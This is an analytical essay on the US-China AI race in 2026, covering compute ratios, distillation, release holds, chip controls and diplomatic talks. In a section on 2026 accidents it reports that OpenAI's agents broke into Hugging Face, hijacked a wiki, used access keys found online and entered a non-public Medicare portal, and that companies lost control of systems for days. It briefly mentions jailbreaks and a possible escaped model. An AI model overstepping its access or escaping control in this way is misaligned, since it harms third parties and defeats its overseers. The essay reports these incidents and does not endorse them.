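In this example, restraint helps more than precautions do, but a rival is willing to accept five times as much risk of war against a leader that takes neither step as against one that takes both. A leader known for cutting safety also benefits less from a peaceful reputation, because its rival still has to fear an accident.

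## The United States and China in 2026: would caution give up the lead?

Americans who oppose a slowdown argue that the United States is too little ahead of China to give up time for precautions. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded, in a remark Rodriguez quotes, that "every month counts". Whether he is right depends on how much of the lead each precaution would use up, and on how much of China's progress comes from following the United States.

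### What the two sides say

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said the United States led the world in superintelligence and would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain it. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, he also called the technology almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed very careful management.

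Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. But he also expects the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

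Dario Amodei wants both a slower race and an American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies and cooperation between governments. His company, Anthropic, is much more hawkish in its paper on AI leadership in 2028. It urges Washington to tighten controls on Chinese developers' access to computing power and to stop them from copying American models, so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a destabilizing close race. These positions are compatible if a bigger lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind.

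Some of the alarm about China also helps the companies that spread it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that the US would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted facial recognition. It also reports evidence that the argument is wrong about what China wants from AI. But the companies could benefit from the argument and still be right, so we can't judge how close China is from their motives.

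Chinese leaders publicly favor coordination. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi Jinping urged joint work with Washington on AI's security risks and insisted that people stay in control of the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Three days before the summit, a ministry spokeswoman responded to a supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries by objecting to ideological lines and closed, exclusive groups in AI (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

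Chinese commentators can be blunter than officials. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) a widely accepted industry technique that American laboratories have recast as theft and a threat to national security.

All this is roughly what one would expect from each country's position in the race, since limits that bind the leader hold it back and help its rival. The speeches are therefore poor evidence of how much danger either government would accept.

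### Which side accepts more risk?

China has had binding rules for longer. Since August 2023 it has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. But the assessments deal heavily with political content, and a model that avoids banned topics may still be very good at hacking.

The United States has no comparable national law, but its government has intervened more forcefully than Trump's speech suggests. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline three days after its release. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the apparent reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *China's Mythos Moment*, also from ChinaTalk, calls the resulting system "de facto involuntary licensing".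 At that point Beijing had not yet shown how it would treat a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Z.ai, one of China's leading developers, expected such a model before the end of the year.

American companies seem to wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing models. ChinaTalk writes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while evidence suggests that Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Chinese developers may do this less because of their attitudes to danger than because they are behind, since a trailing developer's model loses its appeal faster.

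Most Chinese developers also release their best models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A company can't recall weights after people have downloaded them, and users can train the safeguards away. Z.ai says its open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, which reports the scores, notes that nobody had independently verified them and that CyberGym is only one measure of hacking skill. If Z.ai is even roughly right, it gave everyone an ability that Anthropic had decided to restrict. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model closely, which partly offsets the risk.

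Published safety work is harder to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long safety reports and, in 2026, described their accidents in some detail. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025, and the laboratory has tested models against it. But a developer can take precautions without writing about them, or write about precautions it doesn't take.

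The known accidents of 2026 were mostly American. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, downloaded US Census data with access keys they found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. The public knows about many of these cases because OpenAI investigated and disclosed them. A Chinese developer that didn't investigate such cases, or didn't disclose them, would appear to have a better record.

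Chinese and American developers appear to accept different risks, so China can't be assumed to be the reckless party. Chinese developers appear to accept more risk of misuse, because they give away capable models that criminals can modify. The leading American companies probably accept more risk of losing control, because they build the most capable systems and have already lost control of some of them for days at a time. Chinese developers haven't yet had systems that capable, and might handle them no better.

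### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI estimates from release dates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk puts the gap at six to seven months, and would add about two months for the time American companies hold models back before release.

Other measures give different estimates of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Mozilla estimate from September that put open-weight models three to six months behind, and reports that the gap could now widen to nine months. On Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. If American models kept gaining five points every 75 days, as OpenAI's did that autumn, the 18-point gap would equal about nine months of progress. Artificial Analysis changed the index's tests during the same period, so this estimate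 is very rough.

By contrast, the two countries looked almost level in March on Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives a difference of 2.7 percent. Most people's questions are too easy to show differences between the best models, so Arena is a poor guide to hacking or research ability. Heffernan also mentions a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

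The measured gap already reflects the help China gets from drafting, which means staying close behind a leader by learning from its models and published methods. A follower can distill the leader's models, copy techniques that others have proven, or wait to buy older training environments at a fraction of their original price. ChinaTalk also counts espionage as a form of drafting.

To estimate how far behind China would be on its own, ChinaTalk starts from work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP finds that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It calculates from the past relationship between computing power and capability that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation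 experiments to estimate that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole shortens it slightly more than that, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

This estimate depends heavily on the ratio of 16 to one. Parrack, who works at the research organization Forethought, puts the overall American advantage at nine to one. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the American share of computing capacity at 77 percent and the Chinese share at 12 percent, or 6.4 to one. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much computing capacity as a Chinese counterpart.

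These figures count different things, but the table converts all four ratios to months at the same rate and compares the results with a measured gap of 6.5 months. The rate is 3.25 months per doubling of the ratio, which follows from IFP's 13 months for a ratio of 16 if each doubling adds the same number of months.

| American advantage in computing power | Expected lead without drafting | Part of the lead that drafting would have to explain |
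|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (top developers, IFP) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 to 1 (whole countries, Parrack) | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 6.4 to 1 (whole countries in 2025, RAND) | 8.7 months | 2.2 months |
| 3.5 to 1 (one company against another, Parrack) | 5.9 months | None |

If comparing single companies is the right approach, computing power alone explains the gap, and the benefit of following a leader may be very small. There is good evidence that Chinese companies try hard to distill American models. For example, Anthropic has attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges with its models to Alibaba. But the size of a campaign doesn't show how many months it saved.

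### A six-month hold on releases

Many proposed precautions would barely affect the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes typical proposals as relatively cheap. These include publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons. A long delay before release would be more demanding.

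If American companies kept building at full speed but held each new model for an extra six months before anyone outside could use it, Chinese developers would have to learn from models six months older. If learning from American models saves them about six months, as ChinaTalk supposes, they would lose roughly as much time as the American companies' customers would.

The table starts with Chinese developers 6.5 months behind released American models and 8.5 months behind unreleased ones. It shows where those gaps would settle, depending on how much the hold slows Chinese developers.

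| | Gap to the best released American model | Gap to the best unreleased American model |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Hold costs China six months | 6.5 months | 14.5 months |
| Hold costs China three months | 3.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Hold costs China nothing | 0.5 months | 8.5 months |

Even if drafting turns out to be worthless, the American companies keep their lead in what they have built but lose most of their lead in what they sell. That would matter to investors, and lower revenue might eventually leave the companies with fewer chips. ChinaTalk expects them to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

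The policy would look worse for the United States in its first months than later. Chinese developers could still learn from fairly recent American models, so their own models would keep improving while the American models on sale stayed the same. A government that judged the policy by public rankings might abandon it just before it started to slow China down.

Other measures also provide part of this benefit. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defenses have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, China is already losing much of what it gained from distillation, and a hold would take away less. But it may not last, because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct hidden reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers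 have to see the code and many of the model's actions.

A hold on releases does little about accidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### Halving the computing power used for development

Parrack's version of pacing would slow AI development, for example by capping the computing power that companies use for research while they continue to sell and use AI. If both countries had been devoting the same share of their computing power to development and the United States halved its amount, the American advantage in computing power for development would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1.

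By IFP's scaling, halving the ratio shortens the lead by 3.25 months, whatever the ratio was originally. A measured lead of 6.5 months would shrink to a little over three. If drafting always wins back half of the lead that computing power creates, instead of a fixed number of months, the lead would shrink only to about five months. Both estimates agree with ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

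The loss happens only once if computing power keeps growing equally fast in both countries. After that, the lead depends on the speed of research. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power lets a leading American company do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart with equally good AI. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in computing power because additional experiments and AI researchers bring diminishing returns. In his figures, the speed advantage is close to the square root of the computing advantage (√3.5 is about 1.87), so halving the American company's computing power would leave it about 1.3 times as fast. It could cut its computing power to about 29 percent of the current level before the two companies did research at the same speed.

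Chips removed from development can be put to other uses. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5. Parrack argues from this 17-to-one ratio that the United States' advantage lies more in how many AI systems it can run than in a few months' lead on the best model. He would use some of those systems to defend against Chinese attacks. Running many systems helps more with jobs that can be divided among them, such as checking millions of lines of code for flaws, than with jobs that only the best model can do.

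Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not cause any delay, because it could prevent setbacks like OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release. That is possible, but a company with half the chips can still have the same accident if it does nothing useful with the time it saves.

### Pooled chips, failed controls and stolen models

The nine-to-one ratio compares countries' total computing power, but individual companies or projects train the models. Parrack raises the objection that China could pool its computing power while the United States couldn't. In an invented example, four American companies share nine units equally and China puts its single unit into one national project. Each American company then has 2.25 times as much computing power as the project. If each company's share is halved, it has only about 1.1 times as much, and its lead nearly disappears.

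But pooling chips would be difficult. China would have to take them from companies that use them to serve customers, and many of the best chips available to it are in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The rented clusters are also much larger than those built with Chinese chips.

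On November 16 the US government moved to cut off much of that supply. A new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If the rule removed the whole third, the American advantage in frontier training would grow by half. By IFP's scaling, that would add about 1.9 months to the American lead, more than half of what a halving would take away. ChinaTalk's headline figure of six months is higher, but it measures the lead in computing power rather than in model quality.

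According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The rule may already be having some effect, since Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) has allegedly postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips.

Castro argues the opposite in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026). He thinks export controls have persuaded Chinese companies to stop depending on American technology and have helped Huawei improve its own chips, so they delay China now but produce a stronger competitor later. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably still many years behind. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project also expects China's main chipmaker to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, when the group forecasts that AI progress will speed up dramatically. All three could be right, because export controls could hold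 China back for three years and still fail over ten.

If China doubled its computing power, the American lead would shrink by as much as if the United States halved its own. Either change alone would leave the United States a little over three months ahead. Both together would erase the whole measured gap of 6.5 months. A cap on American development is therefore much safer if Washington also enforces its chip controls.

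Theft could erase the lead in a day. Parrack writes that American companies are not on track to secure their models against a hostile state and would probably need help to do so. Holding back releases would increase the danger in one respect, because an unreleased model eight months ahead of anything on sale is a more valuable target. But racing wouldn't protect the models either, and a slower pace would give the companies time to improve their security. China would still need chips to run a stolen model.

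### A misjudged lead and AI that speeds up AI research

Estimates of the gap range from three months to nine, so a government could easily give up more lead time than it has. If the gap is three months, a halving uses up all of it. The average gap may also be the wrong measure. In ChinaTalk's assessment, China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little supervision, and that is the skill most useful for building the next model.

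A gradual policy reduces this danger. The United States could cut development by a fifth, losing about one month by IFP's scaling, and then check whether Chinese models were catching up. It could reverse the cut quickly because it would still have the chips. A limit on building data centers would be much harder to undo.

The hardest objection is that a small lead could become a huge one. Suppose the first country to automate AI research moves ten times as fast from then on. If it does so three months before its rival, it makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed in that time. With a lead of 6.5 months, it would make 65 months' worth. If the leader uses half of that longer lead for precautions, it gives up almost three years' worth of progress but still automates first. If it has misjudged the gap and automates three months after its rival, the rival gets the 30 months' worth of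 progress instead.

This makes a mistake much more serious, which is a good reason to keep some of the lead in reserve. The leader would still have reason to take precautions, because automated research is also the point at which developers are most likely to lose control. Amodei and others called for pacing largely for that reason. Computing power would matter even more then, because the automated researchers need chips to run on. A country with a three-month lead and a large advantage in chips might be better placed than one with a six-month lead and no such advantage.

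On the evidence of late 2026, the United States as a whole would probably keep its lead through a moderate slowdown. By the earlier analysis of safety floors, a more reckless laggard can overtake a careful leader only if the leader's extra precautions delay it by more than its lead. On the central estimates, the delay is not that long in either case. It could be if the lead were only three months, or if chip controls failed at the same time.

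### Where the talks stand

Caution would be less risky for the leader if it knew that its rival was slowing down too. The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but not about slowing down.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that ended on September 25, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they also scheduled the next round of talks for November.

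In mid-November the channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements didn't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be one likely trigger.

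The Chinese side had a similar agenda. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations. It reported in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks could define what counts as a major risk and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to report one. China also wanted to bring more countries into the discussion.

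A working channel between the two governments would at least let Washington warn Beijing quickly that an escaped American model was inside a Chinese network, though Beijing might not believe that the model had escaped.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how it would monitor this, TechRadar reports. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

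UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides then confirmed November 27 as the date of the next AI dialogue. Three days before the meeting was due, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. The dialogue was therefore likely to take place as planned, but a date announced in advance doesn't confirm that it did.

Some Americans think a larger lead would make China more cooperative. Noahpinion argues that Beijing is much more likely to agree to safety measures if the United States is comfortably ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, similarly told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates the talks. He thought September's modest results might already be near the most that current relations allowed.

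A larger lead might also give Washington less reason to offer anything. Stafford and Trager describe a bargain in which the leader shares technology and the laggard stops racing. That bargain isn't available now, because Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead. The United States is instead tightening chip controls while asking China to talk about safety. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, and because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, a dispute over chips or minerals could interrupt it. The trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet before then at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
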